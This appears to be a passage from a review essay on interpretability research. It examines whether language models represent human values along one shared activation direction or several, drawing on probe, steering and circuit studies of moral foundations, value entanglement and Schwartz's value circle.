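Changing the neutral sentences had a much larger effect. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one common pool of 40 neutral statements, instead of matched sentences for each concept, the mean cosine rose to 0.53. That is twice the figure for the moral foundations, even though the six concepts have almost nothing in common. The shared pool caused the rise, because directions measured from the same starting point can have a cosine of 0.5 even when they are unrelated, as described in the discussion of refusal.

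The choice of estimator also affects how much the values appear to overlap. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between foundations was 0.41 with the simpler estimator, the difference of means, and 0.22 with probes. For any single foundation, the directions from the two methods had a cosine of only about 0.7, close to the 0.738 that Padia found for the pooled direction. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the difference of means retains more of what the foundations share, while probes pick out what is specific to each.

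Another check used the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenes that psychologists wrote and tested on human respondents. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions in OLMo-2 7B from five vignettes per foundation and compared them with directions computed the same way from the original sentences. The mean cosine between vignette directions for different foundations was between 0.42 and 0.62, depending on the layer. The vignette direction and the original direction for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21.

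Care and fairness from one dataset typically resembled each other more than care from one dataset resembled care from the other. A direction computed from five vignettes is noisy, which lowers the agreement between datasets, while directions within each dataset overlap more because they share a neutral baseline. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines between datasets as evidence that the directions reflect the model and are not artifacts of the texts. The cosines suggest that the directions have some content in common, but they also show that much of a direction depends on the particular texts used to compute it.

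The direction found for a concept also depends partly on who wrote the texts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) had different language models write contrastive text for six concepts from identical prompts. The two directions for the same concept had a mean cosine of 0.667. A single language model drafted all of Padia's pairs, so its writing style could make the fifteen directions look more alike than the values are.

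### Fourteen models and the case for pluralism

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study of 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half trained to follow instructions. They expanded the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 scenes for each of five foundations, leaving out liberty, and added scenes in which someone breaks only a social convention. They computed directions as differences between mean activations at the last token, then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

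In all seven base models, the five directions separated moral posts from posts about social norms. This is evidence that the structure can form in pretraining, before any training to follow instructions, which matters because Padia also used a base model. The separation was modest, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as "highly separable". At the layer where each direction worked best, the median AUROC across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where 0.5 is chance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts projected lower than the social-norm posts in a third of the layers, on average.

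Yu and colleagues compared the foundations by measuring the distance, in standard deviations, between the projections of posts from each pair. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, at 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12, and care was also fairly isolated. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the distance was 0.07 between loyalty and authority but 0.82 between sanctity and authority. The foundations form roughly three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness with loyalty and authority.

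This pattern matches Reblitz-Richardson's cosines surprisingly well, though it doesn't match the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, loyalty and authority were again the closest pair. Fairness had a cosine of 0.29 with authority and 0.26 with care, and care and sanctity had the lowest average cosines with the rest. Those differences are small for directions based on 32 pairs, but the agreement between different models and methods makes them more credible. Yu and colleagues attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to pretraining and to later training that rewards compliance. Later training can't be the whole explanation, since the pattern also appears in base models.

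A small distance may mean that a model represents loyalty and authority similarly. It may also mean that a direction built from short scenes does not separate Reddit posts about the two. The second explanation is a serious possibility because loyalty was the hardest foundation to detect.

Yu and colleagues argue that the separate directions they found for the moral foundations support pluralism about human morality over harm-based monism. Pluralists, including the proponents of Moral Foundations Theory, hold that morality has several distinct dimensions, while monists hold that it has one, which Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray identify as perceived harm.

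Their comparisons are poorly suited to deciding this. Suppose that the average activation for foundation i is mᵢ = h + uᵢ, where h stands for harm and is the same for every foundation, and uᵢ is specific to one. One of their methods contrasts a foundation with the remaining four:

mᵢ − (average of the other mⱼ) = uᵢ − (average of the other uⱼ)

The shared part h cancels, so the resulting directions would be exactly the same even if h were a hundred times longer than any uᵢ, as a monist might expect.

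The method even makes the average cosine between the directions negative. If all the foundations have equally many scenes, the five differences add up to zero, because each mᵢ is added once and a quarter of it is subtracted four times. When k vectors of equal length sum to zero, the formula for ‖s‖² gives an average cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five foundations. Five unrelated concepts would therefore have a mean cosine of about 0 if each is compared with its own matched texts, 0.5 if all are compared with one neutral pool, and −0.25 if each is compared with the other four.

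Yu and colleagues' main measure of separability uses the social-norm scenes as the contrast, which keeps h in place. But this comparison would give the same result if monism were true, because a single harm direction, labeled as five different values, could separate all five kinds of moral post from posts about etiquette.

The distances between foundations show that the models represent something besides a common factor. A monist can accept this, because betrayal and contamination are different subjects even if both are wrong because of harm. A better test would fit a direction to the harmfulness of cruel acts, then check whether that direction predicts how wrong people find disloyalty or impurity.

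Of the two studies, Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with matched sentences comes closer to measuring how much the directions have in common. In that experiment, 38 percent of each direction's squared length lay along the mean of all six directions, and the other 62 percent was foundation-specific content and noise. This result supports neither a single shared direction nor entirely separate ones. It resembles the human evidence that Yu and colleagues cite, in which the foundations are distinguishable but correlated.

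### Empathy, fairness and accountability

The foundations match Padia's values only in part. Yu and colleagues describe care in terms of kindness, nurturance and dislike of others' suffering, so it is the nearest counterpart to empathy. They found a component of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that aligns with their care direction and responds to text about "empathy and compassion". Fairness appears in both lists. In the theory it covers justice, rights and cheating, which is close to its usual meaning at work.

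Accountability has no counterpart among the moral foundations. The authority foundation concerns respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, whereas accountability means answering for one's own conduct, and leaders may owe it to the people below them. The foundations also include nothing much like privacy, feedback or learning.

Empathy and fairness are therefore the only one of the three pairings that has been measured, even approximately. In OLMo-2 1B, the cosine between care and fairness was 0.26 at layer 7 and 0.25 at the last layer, so each direction accounts for about 7 percent of the other's squared length. If every pair of Padia's fifteen values had a cosine of 0.26, d would have a cosine of about 0.56 with each value, and 69 percent of each value's squared length would be orthogonal to d.

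The figure probably doesn't carry over to Padia's direction, because the foundation probes measure something different. They distinguish text that raises a moral concern from text that doesn't. Many of the scenes Yu and colleagues use for care show cruelty, such as a teenager laughing at somebody fumbling with groceries. In Padia's pairs, both answers respond to the same situation, so the difference between them mostly reflects what makes one answer better rather than which concern is at stake.

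The liberty foundation condemns domination and the authority foundation condemns defiance, so they often support opposite verdicts on the same act. Yet the cosine between their directions in OLMo-2 1B was 0.32 at layer 7 and 0.39 at the last layer, among the highest of all the pairs. The directions probably overlap because both sets of sentences are about power and rules. A high cosine can therefore reflect a shared subject even when the values conflict. Care and fairness could also share a representation of which answer is better even if the cosine between their directions is low.

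## What the shared part measures

The cosines of about 0.26 between moral foundations suggest that separate values have something in common, but the common part may not concern human values. Considerate advice is usually also more pleasant to read and more likely to work, so a direction fitted to it could reflect any of these qualities. Padia tested some of the simpler explanations. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to a broader one, that language models use the same general representation of goodness for deeds, sentences and objects.

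### Sentiment, length and action

Steering Arena reports a cosine of 0.000 between d and a sentiment direction estimated from independent positive and negative texts, and of 0.002 between d and a length direction. Padia had already subtracted sentiment and length from d, which produces cosines near zero, yet the project treats both explanations as ruled out. The sentiment cosine is within 0.0005 of zero, which happens only about 3 percent of the time with two unrelated directions in 5,120 dimensions. The independent texts therefore probably gave nearly the same sentiment direction as the one Padia removed, in which case the check mostly confirms that the subtraction was done correctly.

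The conclusion is better supported for length, because Padia matched the lengths of the answers in each pair. Sentiment is harder to match, because a considerate answer usually sounds nicer than an inconsiderate one.

Padia worried most about action as a confound, because many chosen answers recommend doing something constructive while the rejected ones avoid the problem. Padia estimated the action direction from sentences about acting and not acting that involve no values. In Season 2, before Padia removed this direction, its cosine with d was 0.15, about ten times the chance level. The contrast between action and inaction alone separates the training pairs at 0.84, where chance is 0.5. Steering Arena acknowledges that a probe fitted to these pairs could have become an action detector "and happened not to be".

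The cosine of 0.15 between d and the action direction limits how much action can have contributed to the pairs' gap on d in Season 2. That contribution was 0.15 times the pairs' gap along the action direction. If the answers differed no more in action than along d, the estimated action direction accounted for at most 15 percent of the gap on d.

Padia's sharpest test is a set of six "value-flip" pairs, in which both options are equally active and assertive but one is kind and the other cruel. In one pair, someone confronts an issue directly and either treats everyone with respect or humiliates everyone in public. The kind option scored higher on d in all six pairs. In Padia's first report, the gap between the options was 72 percent of the gap in the training pairs, and in the current report it was about 74 percent.

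Guessing would get all six pairs right about once in 64 tries, so this is reasonable evidence that d follows something besides action. It doesn't show how reliably d does so, because a direction that ranked 61 percent of such pairs correctly would still get all six right about one time in twenty. The missing quarter of the gap could be due to action, or the six pairs could contain a weaker contrast than the training pairs.

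All six also contrast kindness with cruelty, so they don't test privacy, accountability or learning. Holding action constant still lets sentiment vary, since respect is more pleasant to read about than public humiliation. Anything else that makes one option better than the other can also vary.

### What subtracting sentiment can remove

Removing the sentiment direction may also remove part of the value. Pleasant texts often describe people being kind, so a direction computed from pleasant and unpleasant texts is likely to partly encode kindness.

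Suppose that a model represents pleasantness as (1, 0) and human values as (0, 1), at right angles. Suppose also that the sentiment texts give the direction (0.8, 0.6), because the pleasant ones contain more kind behaviour. If the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in value alone, the fitted direction is (0, 1), which is exactly right. Subtracting its sentiment component gives

(0, 1) − 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.48, 0.64)

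which becomes (−0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. Its cosine with the true value direction has dropped from 1 to 0.8. Its cosine with true pleasantness is now −0.6, so pleasant texts lose points merely for being pleasant. A check against similar sentiment texts would still give 0.000.

Whether all sentiment is contamination is also debatable. The answers in an empathy pair differ in how much attention they pay to somebody's feelings, and a model's representation of grief as unpleasant may help distinguish the empathetic answer from the callous one. The cosine between d and sentiment before the subtraction would show how much of d the subtraction removed.

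### Moral, grammatical and economic value

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish three kinds of good that people easily tell apart: moral goodness, grammatical correctness and high price. They started with 17 sentences about actions, which ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and made two sets by writing four versions of each sentence. In the first set, the versions have increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In the second, each version mentions a background object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, from one of four price levels. Each set has 68 sentences, in which moral value is unrelated to grammar or price.

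People's ratings of morality and grammaticality correlated at 0.05. Moral ratings also correlated at 0.05 with economic value, which Cho and colleagues measured by the objects' retail prices rather than by people's judgments.

More than 30 models then rated the sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open chat model, morality ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with grammaticality ratings and 0.73 with economic ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Its economic ratings had a correlation of only 0.30 with the object's price (on a logarithmic scale), and followed the morality of the scene much more closely.

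Morality influenced the other two ratings, but they did not influence the moral ratings. If all three came from a single representation of goodness, grammatical errors should have lowered the moral ratings too, but they had almost no effect. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at about 0.05 with people's grammar ratings.

The activations were similarly lopsided. Cho and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of value as a difference of means and projected the sentences onto it. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical projections had a correlation of 0.75, but the number of errors had no significant effect on the moral projections. The economic results are harder to interpret. Moral and economic projections were positively correlated in early layers but had a correlation of −0.80 at layer 17, even though the model's ratings of the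 two were positively correlated.

To test whether the moral direction v affects the other ratings, Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's component along it:

x′ = x − 2(v·x)v

If v is (1, 0), reversing the component along v turns (3, 1) into (−3, 1). Reversing the moral component in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68, but made its grammar and economic ratings more accurate. The correlation between its economic ratings and true economic value rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change.

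This is hard to reconcile with a single goodness direction that every judgment needs, because reversing such a direction should have made the grammar ratings worse. It is better explained by separate representations, with moral information leaking into judgments where it doesn't belong. However, simply removing the component, the more usual method, had no reliable effect, and Cho and colleagues are not certain why. Moral information may reach the ratings by several routes. Reversing it on one route would then cancel what arrives by the others, while deleting it there would leave the others untouched.

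Two simpler explanations for the leak failed. One was familiarity, since expensive objects often have famous brand names. But when Cho and colleagues recomputed the economic direction from generic items, moral and economic projections were still correlated, on average more strongly than before. The other was rarity, since atrocities and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual in text. Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.49 after controlling for each sentence's improbability.

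Many models don't show the effect. In GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, moral content had a correlation of 0.07 or less with both grammar and economic ratings. GPT-OSS 120B is an open model, so the difference between open and closed models doesn't explain the effect. The effect also didn't depend on the number of parameters. Models from the same family tended to resemble one another, which suggests that training is responsible.

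OLMo-3.1 32B, a close relative of Padia's model, is one of the affected models, with correlations of 0.41 for grammar and 0.89 for economic value. These correlations fell to 0.05 and 0.01 when Cho and colleagues added a one-sentence definition of what the model should rate. The model could evidently distinguish the three kinds of value, but without the definition it may have rated the wrong one. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlations stayed high even with definitions, at 0.51 and 0.59.

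Cho and colleagues looked only at activations in base models, because base models are poor at rating tasks. The projections were correlated in all three base models they tested, so pretraining is enough to produce the overlap. But later training could change it greatly. At one layer of Mistral-Small 24B, the moral-economic correlations of the base and chat versions differed by 1.31, so one must have been positive and the other negative.

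On balance, these results are mildly reassuring about d, because d is fitted to values and the moral direction was mostly free of grammar and price. Moral content did distort the grammatical and economic directions.

### One pathway for every verdict

Prudence, good manners and careful reasoning are closer to Padia's values than grammar and price are, especially since the list includes feedback, learning and leadership, which are partly about doing a job well. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested whether models use the same internal parts to judge conduct by these standards as they do to judge it morally. They studied seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the instruction-trained version of each.

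The study used 227 pairs of short phrases. In 80 pairs the difference is moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In 107 it concerns another norm: prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), aesthetics or the use of evidence. In the other 40 it is descriptive and involves no judgment of conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators saw the intended contrast.

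Liga and colleagues turned each phrase into an unfinished sentence by adding "is morally" or just "is". They measured the model's verdict as the probability that the next word would be one of 14 approving words, such as "justified", minus the probability that it would be one of 14 disapproving words. They defined the model's preference as the difference between its verdicts on the two phrases.

To find what produces the preference, they examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded the change e in the verdict. A head's share of the effect is

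share = |e| / (sum of |e| over all heads)

An earlier search found ten heads in each model that appeared to specialise in morality. On the new pairs, their combined share was about the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 after "is morally" (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 after "is". Removing the ten heads' output after "is morally" typically reduced the preference by 23 percent on moral pairs and 28 percent on pairs about other norms. It also reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, an established benchmark, by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

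These heads had looked moral because the earlier search compared moral phrases with descriptive ones that used a different sentence frame and were about the weather or the safety of buildings. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral phrases, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When Liga and colleagues compared moral phrases with phrases about other norms in the same frame, the ratio dropped to 1.03. They found a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features that seemed to detect moral content. Descriptive phrases that ended in "is morally" activated these features 70 to 99 percent as strongly as moral phrases did.

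The result most relevant to d is that Liga and colleagues found similar directions for moral pairs and for pairs about other norms. For each kind of pair, they subtracted the average activation for the worse phrases from the average for the better ones. The two directions had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. In all 14 models, adding the direction for other norms to the residual stream raised the verdict on moral, other normative and descriptive phrases. The same neurons also responded to both kinds of pair, and in the late layers their average shifts between better and worse phrases had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.94 across the two kinds.

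Those cosines are much higher than the 0.26 between moral foundations, probably in large part because Liga and colleagues, like Padia, contrast better examples with worse ones rather than moral text with neutral text. Padia's fifteen values may therefore have considerably more in common than the foundations do. If so, the common part probably also covers party manners and tent inspections, which would make "pro-human" too narrow a name for it.

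Some of the similarity may come from how the models answered. Liga and colleagues used activations from the last token before the verdict and added the direction three quarters of the way through the model. At that point the model is about to produce a word such as "good" or "wrong", and the possible words are the same for every kind of pair, so the direction may partly represent that an approving word comes next.

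A further experiment with the ten heads somewhat supports this. Models had to choose between options labelled A and B, so their answers contained no evaluative word. Removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets of ten in only six or seven of the 14 models. Padia reads the activation at the end of a finished answer, when the model is not about to give a verdict, so the high cosines may not apply to d.

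The models represent which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues had the models complete "is a matter of", the models favoured the annotators' standard for 81 to 92 percent of the phrases, while guessing among the five standards would give 20 percent. But this information had little effect on their verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with words such as "morality" from the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters. In seven of them, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent, and the preference on other pairs by less or not at all.

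They also wrote 23 twin cases that differ only in who might suffer, such as driving off with your child's seatbelt unfastened or with your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and sentence frame, the preference was stronger when the risk fell on someone else, and it was weaker in none. So these models have something specific to morality, but it is small compared with the mechanism that all verdicts share.

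The evidence comes from short phrases and models of at most 14 billion parameters, none of them from the OLMo family. The ten heads account for only a fifth to a quarter of the preference, and Liga and colleagues cannot say exactly what the heads compute.

Reversing the moral direction improved other judgments in Cho and colleagues' study, while the supposedly moral heads contributed to every judgment in Liga and colleagues' study. These results may be compatible because the tasks were different. Cho and colleagues specified a scale, such as grammar, to which moral content is irrelevant. Liga and colleagues mostly left the model to approve or disapprove by whatever standard suited the phrase. A model could have one mechanism for approval and disapproval and still represent grammar and price separately. Padia's pairs, which contrast good and bad advice and specify no scale, are more like Liga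 and colleagues' task.

### Value as expected success

In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward an agent can expect from its current position, which is unrelated to ethics. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction for this kind of value in the chat model Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which the model has to discover a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as including a dash, from feedback of only +1 or −1. To get the direction, they took the first paragraph written after the discovery and subtracted the average activation before the paragraph satisfied the rule from the average activation afterwards.

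Projections onto this axis were higher when the model expressed confidence in its answer to a mathematics problem, and higher for correct code than for corrupted code. Adding the direction made the model less likely to change its approach halfway through a problem, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of whether the model is likely to succeed at its task, which can be the case even when the task is harmful.

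Part of what d measures could still be whether the advice is expected to work. "Sit with them and say the loss is real" is kinder than calling the pet only an animal, but it is also a better answer to someone who asks how to help. Padia could separate warmth from expected success by pairing warm advice that would fail with cold advice that would work.

### Separating moral from emotional content

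Liga and colleagues tested 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning a raffle, and nobody's conduct is at issue. When the sentence ended in "is", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms. A direction that separates better from worse answers might therefore respond to good fortune as well as to good conduct.

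To control for this, Cho and colleagues wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, ranging from the first warm day after a long winter to a dead rat decomposing behind a cupboard, and combined them with grammatical errors and priced objects as before. If emotional tone had caused the original effect, pleasantness should have distorted the ratings as much as morality did. It distorted the grammar ratings less, with an average correlation of 0.18 in the 11 affected models, compared with 0.37 for morality. For economic value, the result depended on the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, pleasantness had a correlation of 0.85 with the economic ratings, higher than the 0.73 for morality. In OLMo-3.1 32B, the correlation was 0.06 for pleasantness and 0.89 for morality, so Padia's model may belong to a family that distinguishes pleasantness from morality well.

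A second control varies morality while keeping pleasantness roughly constant. In one scene, a stallholder who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after an old man who has overpaid. In its counterpart, the stallholder has sold out by noon and keeps the extra money. Claude Opus 4.8, which Cho and colleagues used in place of human raters for these sentences, gave both scenes 5.0 for pleasantness, but gave the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8.

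Such scenes are hard to write. Morality and pleasantness correlated at 1.00 in the original sentences, and still correlated at 0.57 in the new grammar set and 0.67 in the new economic set. After controlling for pleasantness, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated at 0.30 with its grammar ratings and 0.46 with its economic ones. The original correlation of 1.00 also makes it more likely that Padia's sentiment direction contained some moral content, and that subtracting it removed some of the value content from d.

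Anyone able to run OLMo-3-32B could project both kinds of scene onto d, and the possible explanations predict different results:

| Scenes compared | If d follows human values only | If d follows pleasantness only | If d follows values but Padia removed too much sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest stallholder after a bad morning, dishonest one after a good morning | Honest one scores higher | No difference | Honest one scores higher |
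| First warm day after winter, dead rat behind the cupboard | No difference | Warm day scores higher | Dead rat scores higher |

The test would need more than six pairs. A direction that ranked only 90 percent of such pairs correctly would get thirty out of thirty about one time in twenty-four, so a perfect score on thirty would be much stronger evidence of reliability than one on Padia's six. The test would also need scenes about values other than kindness. Privacy would work well because the worse option is often more enjoyable. For example, reading a colleague's diary aloud to friends may be much more fun than putting it back unread.

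## What one direction leaves out

A projection onto d reduces an answer to one number, so two answers that most people would judge differently can get the same score. Suppose a model represents empathy as (1, 0) and fairness as (0, 1), and d is their sum scaled to length one, (0.71, 0.71). One answer has the activation (3, −1), so it is very empathetic but somewhat unfair. Another has (1, 1), so it is moderately empathetic and moderately fair. Their projections are (3 − 1)/√2 and (1 + 1)/√2, which both equal 1.41.

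### A fixed rate of exchange

In this example, one unit of empathy always makes up for one unit of unfairness. Any single direction implies such a rate between every two values, and the rate comes from the pairs and the estimator, not from anyone's choice. If the two answers in a typical empathy pair are twice as far apart as those in a typical fairness pair, the difference of means gives (0.89, 0.45) instead. A typical empathy improvement, two units long, then adds 1.79 to the score, and a typical fairness improvement, one unit long, adds 0.45, so the empathy improvement counts four times as much. A logistic probe would give yet another rate.

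The list of values also affects the rate. Padia's list contains accountability, ownership and integrity. If the model represents these almost identically, that shared quality gets about three times as much weight as privacy in the pooled direction.

The rate is also the same in every situation. Many people treat some values as limits. They would say that an adviser who passes on a patient's medical records can't make up for it by being warm. A weighted sum can't express such a limit, because enough warmth will always outweigh the leak. A rule that used only the lowest score would give −1 to the first answer above and 1 to the second.

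The exchange rate applies to activations, though, and not directly to texts. A model's earlier layers might detect that the leak spoils the answer and place the whole answer low along d, however warm it is. Reward models show that training can produce something like this. A reward model is a language model trained further on people's choices between answers, usually to guide a chatbot's training. Its last step multiplies the final activation by a fixed vector, so it too reads one number off a direction. But its training can adjust the layers before that step, which can learn trade-offs that a weighted sum of separate values could not express.

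Padia left OLMo-3-32B unchanged and fitted only d, so d can handle such cases only if pretraining had already produced an overall judgment of this kind. Liga and colleagues found a shared verdict mechanism in smaller models, which is some evidence that pretraining does produce one.

### When one number is enough

A coarse summary can still be useful, and how much it loses depends on the texts as well as the model. In everyday advice, the considerate answer is often also the fairer and more honest one. Suppose a researcher scores many answers on all fifteen values, each value's scores have the same variance, and the scores for any two values have a correlation of r. The sum of the fifteen scores then captures (1 + 14r)/15 of the total variance, which is 81 percent if r is 0.8, 53 percent if r is 0.5, and 7 percent if r is 0.

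Pooling also reduces noise. In the earlier calculation, a direction fitted to one value's nine pairs had a cosine of 0.71 with that value's true direction. Under the same assumptions, d, the direction pooled from all 135 pairs, has a cosine of 0.50 with each value's true direction if the true cosine between values is 0.26, and 0.87 if it is 0.8. If the true cosine between values is above about 0.53, d would be closer to the true fairness direction than a direction fitted to the fairness pairs alone.

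With so little data, a single direction is a reasonable choice for ranking ordinary answers. It works less well when values conflict, and Padia's published checks don't cover such cases because each pair illustrates a single value.

### Values on a circle

Conflict between values is central to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, published in 1992. The theory describes ten broad values that people in many cultures recognise and rank differently. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, pursuing personal success often gets in the way of caring for others, and a taste for novelty conflicts with respect for tradition. Later versions of the theory divide the circle more finely.

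Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used a 20-value version in *Steering Geometry* to test whether language models have a similar arrangement. The table below roughly matches their values with Padia's. Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups, and Padia's "feedback" has no obvious place.

| Part of the circle | Schwartz values | Nearest values on Padia's list |
|---|---|---|
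| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism | Learning, boundaries, privacy |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, control of resources, face (public image) | Leadership |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, humility | Safety, conflict resolution |
| Self-transcendence | Dependability, caring, concern for equality and justice, nature, tolerance, objectivity | Empathy, respect, trust, fairness, inclusion, integrity, accountability, ownership |

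Seven Schwartz values have no clear counterpart in the "pro-human" set: stimulation, hedonism, dominance, control of resources, face, tradition and the protection of nature. These are human values too, and Schwartz's theory does not treat any of them as better or worse than the rest.

The choice of which values to pool matters because values spaced evenly around a full circle cancel out, leaving no pooled direction. Imagine a model that represents caring as (0, 1), novelty as (1, 0), success as (0, −1) and tradition as (−1, 0). The four vectors add up to zero. A researcher who pooled only caring and novelty would get the unit vector (0.71, 0.71), and success and tradition would both project onto it at −0.71. The score would then count against anyone who valued success or tradition, simply because the researcher had left those values out.

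In a real model, all values may also share a component. Pooling values from the whole circle would then recover that component, while pooling values from one part would also tilt the result towards that part. Eight of Padia's fifteen values fall in one quarter of the circle, so d may lean away from ambition and status. Anyone who can run OLMo-3-32B could check this by projecting answers that express achievement or tradition onto d.

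### Looking for the circle in activations

Abootorabi and colleagues collected 26,428 examples. Each has a question, an answer that expresses one of the 20 values, and an answer meant to be neutral about that value. Nearly all the examples come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had already labelled with values, and the rest come from psychological questionnaires. For each value, they drew 200 examples and computed a steering vector, which is the average shift that a steering method causes in the residual stream.

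They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, scaled the results to length one and computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values. According to the theory, two values n steps apart on the circle should have a cosine of cos(n × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The main result is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted cosines, which is 1 if the pairs are in the same order on both measures.

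Seven steering methods were compared on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Four of them start from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The simplest is the difference of means. SAS computes the difference inside a sparse autoencoder, SphericalSteer rotates activations towards it, and ODESteer moves them along a curved path. The other three, BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, derive a vector from its effect on the model's output instead of from that difference. The last column below shows how much more often the steered model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

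| Method | Starts from | Rank correlation with the circle | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 10.0 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.46 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Output | 0.12 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Output | 0.11 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 0.03 | 5.5 |

OPT steered about as well as SAS, but its vectors recovered almost none of the circle. A vector can therefore push a model towards a value without reflecting how the model relates that value to others. Steering and recovering the circle were less clearly separate on Llama-3.1-8B, where the three methods that best recovered the circle also steered far better, with gains of 18 to 20 points compared with 6 to 8 for the rest.

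Subtracting the average is the most important step for the question of a single direction. Like Yu and colleagues' contrasts between one foundation and the rest, it removes whatever the vectors have in common, including any common direction, so the study describes only what remains. Abootorabi and colleagues report no cosines between value vectors without the subtraction. Such cosines would be hard to interpret, because in most examples a person wrote the value-expressing answer in support of a proposal, while a language model wrote the other answer, often as an objection to it. These differences recur for all 20 values, so much of what the vectors have in common might reflect human authorship or agreement.

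The result shows that the remainder is not just noise, but it is less certain than the reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ implies, because the calculation treats the 190 cosines as independent although they come from only 20 vectors. Repeating the analysis provides better evidence. The correlation for SAS was 0.45 with entirely new examples and 0.44 with every question and answer paraphrased.

It dropped further, to 0.31, when they favoured arguments with a single value label. The original collection has nearly three examples per argument, so the same argument is often used as an example of several values. If people tend to give neighbouring values to the same argument, the vectors for those values will be similar partly because they come from the same texts. Some of the circle may therefore come from how people labelled the arguments.

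Larger models matched the theory better. For the difference of means, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma-3. Training to follow instructions had the opposite effect, lowering the correlation in Qwen3.5-9B to 0.24 for the difference of means and to 0.33 for SAS. Padia's model is a large base model, so by these trends its values should be fairly well differentiated, and a single direction would miss more than it would in a smaller or instruction-trained model.

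Abootorabi and colleagues also tested a revised set of six moral foundations, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. With the four activation-based methods, pairs of foundations from the same family (individualizing or binding) had cosines 0.04 to 0.10 higher than pairs from different families. Reblitz-Richardson found no such grouping. The theory's division would rank best of the 15 possible ones by chance one time in 15, so the new test is almost as weak as Reblitz-Richardson's.

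The last experiment steered a model towards each value and measured its choices on the other 19. With the activation-based methods, steering towards a value helped its neighbours on the circle more than its opposites. With the output-based methods, this pattern was weak on Qwen and reversed on Llama. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle predicted this pattern slightly better (rank correlation 0.84) than the gain on the target value did (0.78).

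Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But before computing these measures, they subtracted the average effect of steering towards each value and the average effect on each value. If steering towards caring raised the other values by ten points on average but achievement by only two, achievement would count as suppressed. So the experiment can't rule out that steering towards one value raises them all.

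### Dilemmas

A fixed trade-off between values matters most when two of them conflict, so it would help to know how a model represents such conflicts. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-2 1B with 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of six moral foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, which gave a direction for that kind of conflict.

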